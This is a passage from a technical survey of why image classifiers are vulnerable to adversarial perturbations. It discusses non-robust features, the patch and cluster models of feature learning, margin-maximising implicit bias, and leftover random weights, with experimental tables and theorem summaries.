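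A person looking at the new training set sees cats labelled as deer. Only the faint perturbations connect the images to their labels in a way that could help on the real test. Yet the second network, trained on this set, classified ordinary test images with 63.3% accuracy when the targets were random and 43.7% when each target was the next class, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original data and 10% for guessing. On a set of larger photographs in nine broad classes, the corresponding accuracies were 87.9% and 64.4%. If the perturbations merely exploited quirks of the first network, the second should have learned nothing useful from them.

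The next-class version is the stricter test, because the visible content of each image now points to a consistent wrong answer. A network that learned from what people see would call every cat a deer. Ilyas and colleagues measured this too, and repeated the experiment with perturbations aimed at an adversarially trained network:

| Network that the perturbations target | Random targets, correct label | Next-class targets, correct label | Next-class targets, shifted label |
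|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 63.3% | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Adversarially trained | 25.2% | 5.8% | 65.5% |

When the perturbations were aimed at the standard network, the new network relied mostly on them rather than on the visible animal. Perturbations aimed at the robust network rarely change that network's prediction, and the new network trained with them learned to classify cats as deer.

The random-target result is the weaker of the two. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) trained a linear classifier on the random-target images using only ten features that provably survive small perturbations, and it reached 23.5% accuracy on the ordinary test set. When labels are random, a robust feature starts with no correlation to the label, so even a slight perturbation toward the target class makes it informative. In the next-class data, the feature starts out pointing to the wrong class and the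 perturbation is too small to reverse this. The classifier reached only 6.81% there, which is worse than guessing.

### Perturbations that teach nothing

Some adversarial examples come from quirks of a particular network. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) changed the attack so that each step pushed one network towards the target class while keeping ten other networks, trained separately on the same task, on the correct class. The ℓ∞ version fooled its target 98.6% of the time, but only 0.8% of these attacks worked on a freshly trained network, against 52.1% for ordinary PGD. When Nakkiran repeated the next-class experiment with the new perturbations, accuracy was 2.5% on correct labels and 75.9% on shifted labels, so the network had learned nothing useful from the perturbations.

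Nakkiran's runs with ordinary PGD also qualify the original result. At an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, the new network's predictions matched the visible content more often than the perturbation (40.4% against 23.7%). At an ℓ₂ radius of 2.5, they matched the perturbation slightly more often (33.2% against 27.3%). The preference for non-robust features therefore depends on the attack and the training settings.

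A network can be vulnerable to adversarial examples even when its training data lack non-robust features. Nakkiran generated images that were nearly all black or all white, with a little pixel noise and 10% of the labels flipped. A linear classifier can withstand ℓ∞ perturbations of 0.9 on this task. A ResNet18 was robust after one pass over the data, but once it had memorised the flipped labels, it misclassified almost every test image under perturbations of 0.01.

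Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features, only that enough do that fixing the others would not eliminate the problem. They also pointed out that, among five network designs, those that learned more from the next-class images were also fooled more often by attacks made on the original network. Perturbations that don't transfer and that networks don't learn from fit the same trend. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes the two kinds and calls examples that do not directly use predictive features "adversarial bugs".

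Nakkiran's other objection, that the definition is vacuous, is harder to answer. In the earlier toy case, the score x₁ + 10x₂ counts as a useful, non-robust feature, even though x₂ is always 0 and the data contain no faint pattern. Every dataset has non-robust features by this definition, and it can't distinguish a fragile pattern in the data from a robust pattern that is measured in a fragile way. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition is too loose, but say that the experiment shows something stronger, because a network couldn't have learned to recognise ordinary cats from perturbations that carried no information about cats.

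### Filtering the data instead of the network

If standard networks are fragile because of the features in their training data, then changing the data should make standard training produce more robust networks. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by rebuilding every CIFAR-10 training image. For each original, they took an unrelated training image and adjusted its pixels until it produced similar activations to the original in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network. They then gave the adjusted image the original's label. Whatever remains of the starting image can't predict that label, because they chose the starting image without regard to it.

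Standard training on the rebuilt images gave 85.4% standard accuracy and 48.2% robust accuracy at an ℓ₂ radius of 0.25. On the original images, standard training gave 4.5% robust accuracy and adversarial training gave 82.5%. When the reference was a standard network instead, training on the rebuilt images gave 87.7% standard accuracy and 0.8% robust accuracy. So much of the fragility, though not all of it, comes from the training data.

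They also worked out exactly how adversarial training reweights features in a linear problem. Two classes follow normal distributions around opposite means, and the most accurate classifier weights each independent coordinate by its mean divided by its variance. Suppose one coordinate has mean 1 and variance 1, and another has mean 0.1 and variance 0.01. They predict the label equally well, but a shift of 0.2 reverses the second one's mean. The classifier gives them weights of 1 and 10. Ilyas and colleagues proved that adversarial training with a small ℓ₂ radius leaves the learned means alone and replaces each variance σ² with

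σ²/2 + h + √(hσ² + σ⁴/4)

where h is near zero for very small radii and larger for larger ones. With h = 0.1, the variances become about 1.19 and 0.137, and the weights become 0.84 and 0.73. The fragile coordinate loses its tenfold advantage, and the sturdy one barely changes.

This calculation takes the features as given. A neural network first has to learn them during training, and Li and Li set out to show which ones it learns.

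### Images made of patches

Li and Li treat an image as a set of P patches, as a convolutional network does when it applies the same small filters across a picture. Each class j has a robust feature u_j and a non-robust feature v_j. These are perpendicular directions of length 1, each lying along a single coordinate of the patch. In an image of class y, every patch has one of two forms:

robust patch: x_p = α·u_y + noise

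non-robust patch: x_p = β·v_y + noise

An image has a few patches with strong, robust features, such as a cat's ears, and many patches with weak, non-robust features, such as bits of fur texture that look like noise to a person. The strength of the robust features, α, is much larger than the ℓ∞ perturbation radius ε, while the strength of the non-robust features, β, is at most ε. An attacker can therefore replace a non-robust feature with one from another class, but can only slightly weaken a robust feature.

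The network has two layers. It scores class i by applying m filters w to every patch and adding up the responses:

F_i(X) = the sum over filters and patches of φ(w·x_p)

The function φ is a smoothed ReLU. It is zero for negative inputs, proportional to z^q for small positive z, and linear for larger z. The main case is q = 3.

Li and Li first prove that either kind of feature alone is enough to fit the data. If each class has a single filter, γ·v_i, that detects its non-robust feature, then as the scale γ grows, the correct class's score becomes much larger than the others and the standard loss comes close to zero. But the robust error is close to 100%, because replacing v_y with another class's feature in the weak patches changes the prediction. If the filters are instead γ·u_i, which detect the robust features, both the standard loss and the robust error come close to zero.

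The robust solution needs a large margin because an attacker can add ε of another class's robust feature to every patch. The real robust patches must therefore outweigh ε times the number of patches. The theory guarantees this by fixing the number of patches and making α far larger than ε.

The standard loss can't distinguish the two solutions, so which one the network learns depends on how it is trained. Theorem 4.3 shows that after polynomially many steps of standard training from random weights, the network classifies every training image correctly and makes almost no errors on new ones. It still classifies images almost perfectly when their robust features are deleted, but a perturbation that replaces the non-robust features makes it misclassify nearly every input. As in the purification model, the perturbation does not depend on the network's weights, so it transfers between networks.

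Theorem 4.4 covers adversarial training with a one-step attack, also starting from random weights. The trained network classifies the training images correctly under every perturbation within the radius, and its robust error on new images is close to zero. The network also classifies images correctly from their robust features alone.

### A race between two coefficients

The proofs track the component A of each class-i filter along u_i and its component B along v_i. The other components stay small throughout. The argument is easiest to follow without noise.

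A robust patch of strength α produces an input of αA to φ. For q = 3 and small inputs, the slope of φ is proportional to the square of its input. Gradient descent moves the filter along each patch by an amount proportional to this slope, so a robust patch adds (αA)² × α = α³A² to A, up to a constant. Weak patches do the same for B. Each step of standard training is therefore

A ← A + c·A² × (the sum of α³ over the robust patches)

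B ← B + c·B² × (the sum of β³ over the non-robust patches)

Here c combines the learning rate with the network's current error on the class, which hardly changes early on.

Li and Li simulated images with one robust patch of strength 2 and fifteen non-robust patches of strength 1. The sums are 2³ = 8 for the robust feature and 15 × 1³ = 15 for the non-robust one. This is less than a twofold difference, but the squares turn it into a rout. If the steps are small enough to treat time t as continuous, the equations have the solutions

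A = A₀ / (1 − 8cA₀t) and B = B₀ / (1 − 15cB₀t)

If A and B start equal, B grows very rapidly as t approaches 1/(15cB₀). By then, A is only 15/7, or about 2.1, times its starting value. Once B is large, the network classifies the training images confidently, so the error inside c drops towards zero and A almost stops growing. In the full theorem, B reaches about log d, where d is the number of coordinates in a patch, while A stays near its random starting size of about 1/√d.

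The outcome depends heavily on the number of weak patches and on q. Standard training would favour the robust feature if there were seven weak patches instead of fifteen, which would make the sums 8 and 7, or if q were 4, which would make them 16 and 15. Li and Li rule out such cases by assuming that the weak patches have by far the larger sum. Their theorem explains why gradient descent learns many weak patterns rather than a few strong ones when this assumption holds, but whether photographs satisfy it must be tested empirically.

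Adversarial training changes the strengths. The one-step attack moves each patch against the gradient of the correct class's score, by the attacker's step size times the gradient, up to the limit ε. In a non-robust patch this gradient lies along v_i and is proportional to the sum of B³ over the filters. After the attack, the patch has strength

β − min(ε, s × the sum of B³)

where s is proportional to the attacker's step size. The growth equation for B now uses this reduced strength. The equation for A changes in the same way, with α and A in place of β and B.

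In the first phase of training, all the filters are small, so the sum of B³ is tiny and the attack has almost no effect. The growth terms are still 8 and 15, and the network starts to learn the non-robust feature as it would in standard training.

The second phase begins when the sum of B³ reaches about 1/s. With ε = 1.2, the attack can now push the weak patches from strength 1 to below zero, where φ is flat, so their growth term drops to 0. The robust patch never falls below 2 − 1.2 = 0.8, so its growth term is at least 0.8³ = 0.512. This term is close to 8 at first, because the attack on the robust patch is weak while A is small. B therefore stalls, while A keeps growing until it overtakes B.

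The first phase depends a good deal on the choice of attack. Li and Li's attacker takes a step proportional to the gradient, so the step is tiny when the filters are tiny. In these equations, an attacker who always used the full radius would cancel the weak patches from the start, and B would never gain an early lead.

### Tests on simulated and real images

Li and Li's simulation used two classes, 100 coordinates per patch, 100 training images and 100 filters per class. Standard training learned mainly the non-robust features throughout. Under adversarial training, the network first reached perfect standard accuracy while its robust accuracy was still zero. Near step 150, the non-robust component levelled off, and the robust component and robust accuracy began to rise.

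The simulation illustrates the race better than it does the guarantee, because its settings (α = 2, ε = 1.2 and 16 patches) don't provide the margin that the robust solution needs. An attacker who added 1.2 of the other class's robust feature to every patch would give that class a total of 19.2, against 0.8 for the correct class.

For real images they used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They took over the rebuilding method of Ilyas and colleagues and made two versions of each dataset, a "non-robust" one that matches the hidden responses of a standard network and a "robust" one that matches those of an adversarially trained network. They then measured how well other training runs classified each version:

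| Dataset and training | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Non-robust version | Robust version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 99.56% | 0.04% | 88.11% | 44.61% |
| MNIST, adversarial | 99.41% | 94.43% | 39.49% | 69.19% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 95.74% | 0.00% | 91.79% | 61.26% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 86.28% | 45.13% | 10.88% | 67.88% |
| SVHN, standard | 96.84% | 0.16% | 73.91% | 65.38% |
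| SVHN, adversarial | 91.99% | 58.55% | 35.50% | 77.04% |

Every change is in the direction the theory predicts, but the changes differ greatly in size. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training cut accuracy on the non-robust version by 81 percentage points, almost to chance, and raised accuracy on the robust version by less than 7 points. The theory predicts that standard training learns almost nothing of the robust features, but the standard network already classified 61% of the robust version correctly.

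The test is also partly circular because it uses an already robust network to identify robust features. The non-robust images are similar to adversarial examples. In the work by Ilyas and colleagues, such images tended to look like the unrelated picture they started from, but a standard network responded to them as if they were the original dataset image. A robust network resists this kind of manipulation, so its poor score on these images adds little to what its robust accuracy already shows. Its good score on the robust images could likewise mean only that adversarially trained networks resemble one another.

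The argument is only partly circular, though. The method does not guarantee that standard training on the robust version will produce a more robust network, yet Ilyas and colleagues found that it does, even for a different network design. The test did not predetermine the standard network's 61% either, and that result counts against the theory.

Li and Li also tried attacks built from each kind of feature. They altered CIFAR-10 images, within an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, to move a reference network's hidden responses towards its responses to a random image from a chosen class, then tested the altered images on a separate network. When that network was standard-trained, 54% to 80% of attacks made with a standard reference succeeded, depending on the pair of classes, compared with 1% to 11% of those made with an adversarially trained reference. The order reversed when the network under attack was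 adversarially trained. For dogs altered to resemble cats, 15% of attacks succeeded with the standard reference and 26% with the robust one. This reversal would be expected if the robust network's remaining errors come from the features it still uses, but equally if attacks simply transfer best between networks trained the same way.

### Amplifying neglected features or trimming learned ones

Yuanzhi Li co-wrote both the patch-model theory and the purification theory, but they differ on how much of the robust features standard training learns. According to Allen-Zhu and Li's purification theory, a standard-trained network has already learned a large part of each robust feature, and adversarial training removes a small fragile part. In the patch model, standard training has hardly begun to learn the robust features, and adversarial training strengthens them.

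The evidence from the relabelled images is inconclusive. It shows that perturbations carry information about the label, but the attack in Allen-Zhu and Li's model also follows a direction that correlates with the label. When the noise is low, a network could learn to classify ordinary inputs from that direction too.

The cosine between a standard-trained unit's weights before and after adversarial training is more telling. Purification predicts at least about 0.8, which is what Allen-Zhu and Li reported for most units in their image networks. In the patch model, a filter that points along v_i has to acquire a large component along u_i, which is perpendicular to it. If the two components end up equal, the cosine is 0.71, and it falls towards zero as the robust one takes over. (Li and Li's theorem starts from random weights, so this prediction extends their model.)

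If the cosine between the old and new weight vectors is 0.8, 36% of the new vector's squared length lies outside the old direction, which leaves room for a substantial new feature. The makeup of that 36% matters more than its size. If purification is right, it should consist of many small components spread over patterns that the network's other units already detect. If Li and Li are right, it should be concentrated on a few patterns that the standard network barely responded to.

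Accuracy on the robust versions of the datasets is a rougher check. It should already be high before adversarial training under purification, but low under the patch model. The rise from 61% to 68% on CIFAR-10 looks more like trimming, while the rise from 45% to 69% on MNIST could involve more amplification.

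## Why standard training averages features when data form clusters

In the patch model, standard training produces a fragile network because the images contain many weak patterns. Standard training can also produce a fragile network when each pattern is robust on its own. Suppose the data form well-separated clusters, several to a class, such as breeds within the class "dog". A classifier that recognised each cluster separately would be hard to fool, but a two-layer ReLU network tends to learn the sum of the features of all the clusters in a class. A small perturbation in the direction opposite to that sum then reverses the network's answer.

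### The margin that training maximises

Once a network classifies every training example correctly, training can keep lowering the loss by scaling up the weights. Doubling every weight and threshold in a two-layer ReLU network multiplies its output by four, which doesn't change any predictions but reduces the logistic loss. The weights therefore grow without limit, and only their direction affects the predictions.

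Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, worked out which directions training favours. They define the normalised margin of a two-layer network as

the smallest value of y·f(θ, x) over the training examples, divided by ‖θ‖²

They proved that once the loss is low enough, a smoothed version of this quantity never falls under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. An example's loss shrinks exponentially as its score improves, so the examples with the worst scores dominate the gradient. Any direction in which the weights settle satisfies the first-order conditions for an optimum of this problem:

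minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to y·f(θ, x) ≥ 1 for every training example

These are called the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. A network can satisfy them without having the largest possible margin.

For a linear classifier without a threshold, the normalised margin (with ‖θ‖ in place of ‖θ‖²) is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training example, so a larger margin means more robustness. Lyu and Li suggested that longer training might make neural networks more robust too, and they saw a noticeable improvement in their experiments. But for a ReLU network the margin gives only a lower bound on that distance, and a network with a smaller margin can be much more robust than one with a larger margin.

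### An example with 100 clusters

In this example, the inputs have d = 10,000 coordinates and form k = 100 clusters, 50 in each class. The cluster centres μ₁, …, μ₁₀₀ are perpendicular and have length √d = 100, so any two are √(2d) ≈ 141 apart. Each input is a centre plus noise of about 1 in each coordinate. The noise vector also has length about 100, but it moves the input by only about 1 in any given direction, so we can ignore it in the calculation.

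Three networks output 1 at every positive centre and −1 at every negative one:

- The averaged network has two units and computes ReLU(P·x) − ReLU(N·x), where P is the sum of the positive centres divided by d, and N is the same for the negative centres.
- A network of separate detectors has one unit per cluster, ReLU(μⱼ·x/d), and adds or subtracts it according to the cluster's class.
- A network of separate detectors with thresholds uses ReLU(2μⱼ·x/d − 1) instead.

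An attacker can fool the averaged network on a positive input by subtracting 1% of every positive centre and adding 1% of every negative one. P·x falls from 1 to 0.5 and N·x rises from 0 to 0.5, so the score drops to zero. The perturbation has length 0.01 × √100 × 100 = 10, or √(d/k) in general.

Separate detectors without thresholds are hardly better. The attacker can slightly activate all 50 detectors of the wrong class at once, so a perturbation of length about 14 is enough to change the classification. With thresholds, the input must move a distance of 50 towards a wrong detector's centre to turn that detector on, or 50 away from the right detector's centre to turn the right one off.

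| Network | Shortest perturbation that brings the score to zero | Squared size of the weights, ‖θ‖² |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged | 10 | 0.28 |
| Separate detectors | 14 | 2 |
| Separate detectors with thresholds | 50 | 200 |

The last column gives the smallest weight size that produces the same outputs when the two layers are rescaled against each other. All three networks output 1 and −1 at the centres, so the one with the smallest weights has the largest normalised margin. Ranking the three by normalised margin reverses their ranking by robustness. Averaging keeps the weights small because one unit serves 50 clusters, and thresholds add to the size because they count as weights.

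Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, use a similar example with d perpendicular training points. A perturbation of length 2√2 reverses the output of the detectors without thresholds, however large d is. The detectors with thresholds withstand perturbations of length up to nearly √d/2, although their margin is smaller.

The number of clusters matters as much as the network. With only one cluster per class, k = 2 and √(d/k) ≈ 71, which is half the distance between the centres, and averaging does no harm.

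### Why every such network has the same weakness

The example compares three hand-built networks, whereas training could in principle reach some other solution. The KKT conditions rule out a robust one. They require each hidden weight vector to be a combination of training examples:

wⱼ = vⱼ × the sum over examples of [ λᵢ · yᵢ · 1(unit j is on for xᵢ) · xᵢ ]

Here vⱼ is the unit's output weight, and λᵢ is nonnegative, and zero for examples whose score exceeds the margin. (At the point where a ReLU switches on, the indicator can take any value between 0 and 1.) The weights of a unit with positive vⱼ therefore add positive examples and subtract negative ones. If the examples are nearly perpendicular, moving an input against the signed sum y₁x₁ + y₂x₂ + … lowers the input to every positive unit and raises the input to every negative one, and these small effects add up across the units.

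Vardi and colleagues proved that, for m training examples in balanced classes, a perturbation in this direction with a length of order √(d/m) reverses the network's output on every example. The result holds for any width and any starting weights, provided that training fits the data. A network with one thresholded unit per example would withstand perturbations of order √d.

Their theorem covers only training inputs and requires that there be few of them. For random points on a sphere, the number of inputs m can be at most about √d/log d. Their experiments suggest that this limit comes from the proof. In networks trained on up to d^1.5 random points, with d between 100 and 1,000, one short perturbation still reversed the label of every example on or near the margin, and at least 92% of the examples were that close. Changing the network width from 100 to 8,000 units made almost no difference.

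*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to new inputs by replacing perpendicular examples with nearly perpendicular clusters. The proof needs at least k(ln d)² training examples, or about 85 per cluster for d = 10,000, and allows far more. Every network that satisfies the KKT conditions then classifies almost all new inputs correctly. Yet a single perturbation along the signed sum of the cluster centres, of length order √(d/k), reverses its answer on almost all of them. A network with k hidden units can be just as accurate and withstand perturbations of length √d/8. When the clusters are tight, even copying the label of the nearest training example is robust to perturbations of order √d.

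The same bias towards large margins therefore protects the network from overfitting and makes it vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. As in the purification and patch models, the perturbation depends on the data and not on the particular network, so it transfers to other networks.

The theorem describes the direction the weights converge to, but they may approach it only at a rate of about 1/log t, so a real training run can stop well short of it. The assumption on the clusters is also strict at realistic sizes. For d = 10,000 and perpendicular centres, it allows at most 26 clusters when the noise is 0.01 per coordinate, and only two when the noise is 0.1. The assumption also guarantees that a linear classifier can separate the classes, although Frei and colleagues conjecture that the theorem holds even when one cannot.

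### Units that learn the average of a class

The KKT conditions show that the trained network is fragile, but not what its units have learned. In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) tracked gradient descent from small random weights, with the output weights fixed. They proved that every positive unit comes to point along the sum of the positive cluster centres, and every negative unit along the sum of the negative ones. The trained network is therefore close to the averaged network in the example. It is almost perfectly accurate on natural inputs but almost always wrong under perturbations of order √(d/k). The result holds after a finite number of steps, so it doesn't depend on slow convergence to a KKT point.

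The averaging happens because the ReLU has slope 1 for every input that activates a unit, however weakly. Early in training, all the positive clusters that activate a positive unit therefore contribute equally to its updates, moving its weights towards the sum of those clusters. In the purification model, by contrast, a rising threshold lets each unit align with one pattern, and only a small mixture of the others remains.

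The proof needs d to be at least of order k¹⁰. If the hidden constant were 1, ten clusters would require ten billion coordinates. The paper notes that its conditions may not be the tightest possible. In a simulation with ten clusters and 3,072 coordinates, the units still learned averages.

They found a similar pattern in image features. They merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five, took a ResNet18 already trained on CIFAR-10, and replaced its final layer with a small two-layer network. When they trained this network on the two merged labels, its weights aligned about equally with the average features of all five classes in a group. With the original ten labels, each weight vector aligned mainly with one class. The experiment shows how the last two layers combine clusters that the earlier layers have already formed, but not that the filters in those earlier layers are averages.

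### Training on finer labels

Li and colleagues proved that, in their model, giving each cluster its own label instead of merging clusters under one label prevents the averaging. They train a network to predict which of the k clusters an input belongs to, then subtract the total probability of the negative clusters from that of the positive ones to classify the input as positive or negative. With these labels, standard training aligns each unit with a single cluster centre, and the classifier withstands perturbations of order √d. It needs no explicit thresholds, because the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, lets the largest score dominate many small ones.

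The labels alone don't determine this outcome. A network whose unit for cluster j points along μⱼ plus the sum of all the centres in its class also predicts the clusters almost perfectly, but it fails under perturbations of order √(d/k). Gradient descent avoids that solution, so its implicit bias helps robustness here.

Li and colleagues also trained whole ResNet18 networks on either two labels or ten and tested both on the two-label task. The two labels were odd and even digits for MNIST and the merged groups for CIFAR-10. The networks trained on ten labels were more robust to PGD on both datasets. But ordinary CIFAR-10 networks train on all ten labels and are still fragile, so ten labels are not enough for robustness. A class such as "dog" may contain many more clusters, and nobody has labels for most of them.

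### Changing the activation function

Another remedy keeps the two labels and changes how strongly each cluster pulls on a unit. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, replace the ReLU with a polynomial version,

ReLU(w·x)ᵖ / ‖w‖ᵖ⁻¹

where p = 1 gives the ordinary ReLU. Early in training, a cluster whose centre makes an angle with cosine c to the unit now pulls with a strength proportional to cᵖ⁻¹. With p = 3, a centre at cosine 0.2 pulls four times as hard as one at cosine 0.1. The unit turns towards the nearest centre, which then pulls harder still, much as the larger coefficient wins the race in the patch model.

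Min and Vidal calculated how robust the two networks would be. In the 100-cluster example, the averaged network fails at a perturbation length of about 10, and the network with separate polynomial detectors fails at about 71. The detectors need no thresholds, because raising small responses to a power makes them negligible. In 2024 they conjectured that training reaches these two networks, and supported this with simulations and a partial analysis. Li and colleagues then proved the part of the conjecture about ReLU networks in a slightly different setting.

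The other half appeared in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* (Min and Vidal, 2025). A GMM, or Gaussian mixture model, describes data made of normally distributed clusters. If the classes are balanced, an attacker who can move inputs by half the distance between cluster centres can fool any classifier on at least half of them. A classifier that picks the nearest cluster centre withstands perturbations of almost any shorter length. Min and Vidal proved that, for tight clusters and p above 2, gradient flow on unperturbed data finds a network that comes close to this optimum.

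This result requires more than perpendicular clusters. In a simulation with 20 clusters and 2,000 coordinates, an ordinary two-layer ReLU network, a four-layer one, a network with the smooth tanh activation and a linear classifier all fell well short of the optimum. The proof also uses squared loss and requires each unit to start clearly closer to one centre than to the others, which random weights in high dimension don't satisfy. In simulations, training from random weights still produced the robust network, provided the weights were small. Large initial weights left the network fragile, because the data lie close to a few directions and training does little to correct the weights in the other directions.

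The benefit is less well understood on real images. In Min and Vidal's 2024 experiments on odd and even MNIST digits, networks became more robust as p increased, and their standard accuracy improved slightly. But the units did not learn individual digits, so the theory doesn't explain the improvement. Min and Vidal suspect it comes from more varied hidden responses within each class.

### Adversarial training as one remedy among several

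In the cluster model, fragility requires many clusters per class, labels that merge them, and a network whose training favours the sum of the cluster features. Changing any one of these conditions can remove the fragility. Finer labels require knowing the clusters, and the polynomial activation relies on the data having a suitable cluster structure, while adversarial training requires only a perturbation radius.

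In the 100-cluster example, an attack of radius 30 can reverse every answer of the averaged network, so scaling up its weights raises the worst-case loss, which adversarial training tries to minimise. Scaling up the weights of the thresholded detectors drives that loss towards zero, because they still give the correct class a score of at least 0.4 under attack. The detectors therefore do better on this objective, but none of these theorems shows that adversarial training would find them.

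If adversarial training separated averaged features into individual cluster centres in image networks, it would have to turn the hidden weights through a large angle. The cosine between the sum of five perpendicular centres of equal length and any one of them is 1/√5, or about 0.45, and with 50 centres it is 0.14. Most units in Allen-Zhu and Li's image networks turned less than that. Either those units did not hold such simple averages, or adversarial training made the networks more robust without separating them.

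## Sensitivity to directions in which the data do not vary

The attack on averaged features moves an input along the cluster centres, directions in which natural inputs also vary. A network's output can also change when an input moves perpendicular to the data. In the toy case, the score x₁ + c·x₂ was fragile because it depended on x₂, which is always 0 in the data, so the data did not determine c. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) attributes this dependence in trained networks to randomness that remains from the initial weights. Haldar and colleagues argue that training itself creates it.

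### Random weights that training never touches

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi study a two-layer ReLU network with m hidden vectors wⱼ, output weights vⱼ and no thresholds. Gradient descent trains only the hidden vectors, and each output weight stays fixed at ±1/√m. Each hidden vector starts as D independent random numbers with variance 1/D, a standard choice. The data must lie in a linear subspace of dimension d, a flat sheet through the origin, but can have any labels and any arrangement within it.

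The proof that some weights never change takes only a few lines. Write each hidden vector as wⱼ = qⱼ + pⱼ, where qⱼ lies in the subspace and pⱼ is perpendicular to it. For each example (x, y), gradient descent adds

η · ℓ′ · y · vⱼ · 1(unit j is on) · x

to wⱼ. As before, η is the learning rate and ℓ′ is larger for badly classified inputs. Everything in front of x is a single number, so the update is a multiple of x and lies in the subspace. It leaves pⱼ exactly as it was. The network's output on the data doesn't depend on pⱼ either, because pⱼ·x = 0 for every x in the subspace.

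In MNIST, for example, the corner pixels are black in every training image, so a weight attached to one of them keeps its random starting value unless something other than the data changes it.

Each leftover pⱼ has g = D − d independent components of variance 1/D, where g is the dimension gap, so its squared length is about g/D. Its length is therefore close to 1 when most directions are perpendicular to the data.

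An attacker can use all the leftovers at once. To lower a positive score, the attacker moves the input by a multiple α of

−(sign(v₁)p₁ + … + sign(v_m)p_m)

Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular to each other, so this changes the input to unit j by about −α·sign(vⱼ)·g/D. Units that raise the score receive less input, and units that lower it receive more. If k of the score-lowering units are already on, the score falls by at least about αkg/(D√m). The vector itself has a length of about √(mg/D). The perturbation that cancels the score therefore has a length of about

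f(x) × (m/k) × √(D/g)

Theorem 5.1 gives an upper bound of this form with an extra factor of 8√2, or about 11. If a quarter of the units are on and lower the score, and g is close to D, the estimate is 4 times the score and the proven bound is about 45 times the score. An input with D coordinates of size 1 has length √D, which is 100 when D = 10,000. Melamed and colleagues estimate that training effectively stops before the lowest score exceeds about (log D)², so for large enough D the perturbation is tiny relative to the input.

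The theorem also requires g to be at least 32(m − 1)log(m²D). For images the size of MNIST's, that allows at most three hidden units, and for CIFAR-10 at most eight. Melamed and colleagues call this a limitation of their proof technique. The lower bound on the gradient has no such restriction. The perpendicular part of the score's gradient is at least √(ag/2D), where a is the share of units that are on.

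The same attack direction works for every input, but it depends on the network's random initialization. Two networks initialized independently have almost perpendicular leftover random weights, so an attack that uses only one network's leftover weights should hardly affect the other. Real attacks often transfer between networks, so leftover random weights can explain only part of the networks' vulnerability.

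### Smaller starting weights and weight decay

If the leftovers are the problem, making them smaller should help. Melamed and colleagues show that reducing the standard deviation of the starting weights from 1/√D to 1/(D√2) limits the perpendicular gradient to 1/√D. At that slope, changing the score by 1 takes a perturbation of length √D, about as long as the input itself. (The gradient at one point is only a guide, because a long perturbation can switch other units on.)

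Weight decay has the same effect more gradually. With decay strength λ, each step multiplies pⱼ by 1 − ηλ, and the data produce no gradient to offset the decay. For D = 10,000 and ηλ = 0.0001, reaching the same limit takes about 50,000 steps.

In experiments on three-layer networks, shrinking the first layer's starting weights increased the perturbation length needed for unrestricted attacks and for attacks perpendicular to the data subspace. The length needed for attacks within the subspace hardly changed. The experiments used points on a 28-dimensional sphere inside a 784-dimensional space and MNIST images reduced to 32 principal components.

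Images whose dimension has not been reduced lie only approximately in a low-dimensional linear subspace. Melamed and colleagues found that 95% of the variance lies in 153 directions for MNIST and 216 for CIFAR-10. The other directions hold the remaining 5%, so gradient descent still changes most of the weights in those directions, though perhaps slowly.

### Small shifts that training picks up

Haldar and colleagues object that the leftover perpendicular parts pⱼ stop mattering if training continues long enough, because the weights grow without limit while pⱼ stays the same size. In the limit, the KKT conditions imply that every hidden vector is a combination of training examples, so it has no perpendicular part when the data lie in a subspace.

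The objection is correct in the limit, but training approaches that limit very slowly. In the formula above, the attack's length grows in proportion to the score. Under the logistic loss, the score grows roughly with the logarithm of the training time, so training a hundred times longer adds only about 4.6 to the score. Haldar and colleagues accept that the starting weights still matter in practice but don't regard them as the main cause of off-manifold attacks.

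In their own model, each cluster also sits slightly outside the subspace. An input from cluster r is

x = M(μᵣ + ξ) + ζᵣ + ω

The d-dimensional signal consists of a cluster centre μᵣ of length √d and variation ξ within the cluster. The matrix M places this signal in D dimensions without changing any distances. The vector ω is noise of length at most 1. The new term ζᵣ is a random shift, drawn once for each cluster, with D independent entries of variance τ².

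The KKT combination of training examples now has a perpendicular part, which comes from the examples' shifts and noise. Training produces this part whatever the initial weights, and adds up the shifts of different clusters much as it averages cluster centres. An attacker can exploit this part by moving the input against the signed sum of the shifts. That direction depends on the data, so the attack should transfer between networks.

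Theorem 4.2 gives the size of the attack on a network that has converged. Let k be the number of clusters and c the share of them in the smaller class. With high probability, a perpendicular perturbation reverses the network's answer, and its size is at most of order

ℓ₂ norm: d / (c√(kgτ²))

ℓ∞ norm: d√(2 log 2g) / (cgτ)

An on-manifold perturbation with an ℓ₂ length of order √(d/k)/c also works, which matches the earlier result of Frei and colleagues for clusters.

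The ℓ₂ bound depends heavily on the size of the shifts. The last column below ignores constants and uses the earlier example of 100 clusters, with d = 10,000 and c = 1/2:

| Variance of the shift, τ² | Length of the shift | ℓ₂ bound as D grows | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| d/D | √d | √(d/k)/c | 20 |
| 1/D | 1 | d/(c√k) | 2,000 |

The cluster centres in the example are only about 141 apart. A bound of 2,000 is therefore useless, since an attacker could move the input to another cluster with a much shorter perturbation. With the longer shifts, the bound is useful but no better than the one for on-manifold attacks. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the network is most vulnerable in the perpendicular directions when perturbations are measured in the ℓ₂ norm.

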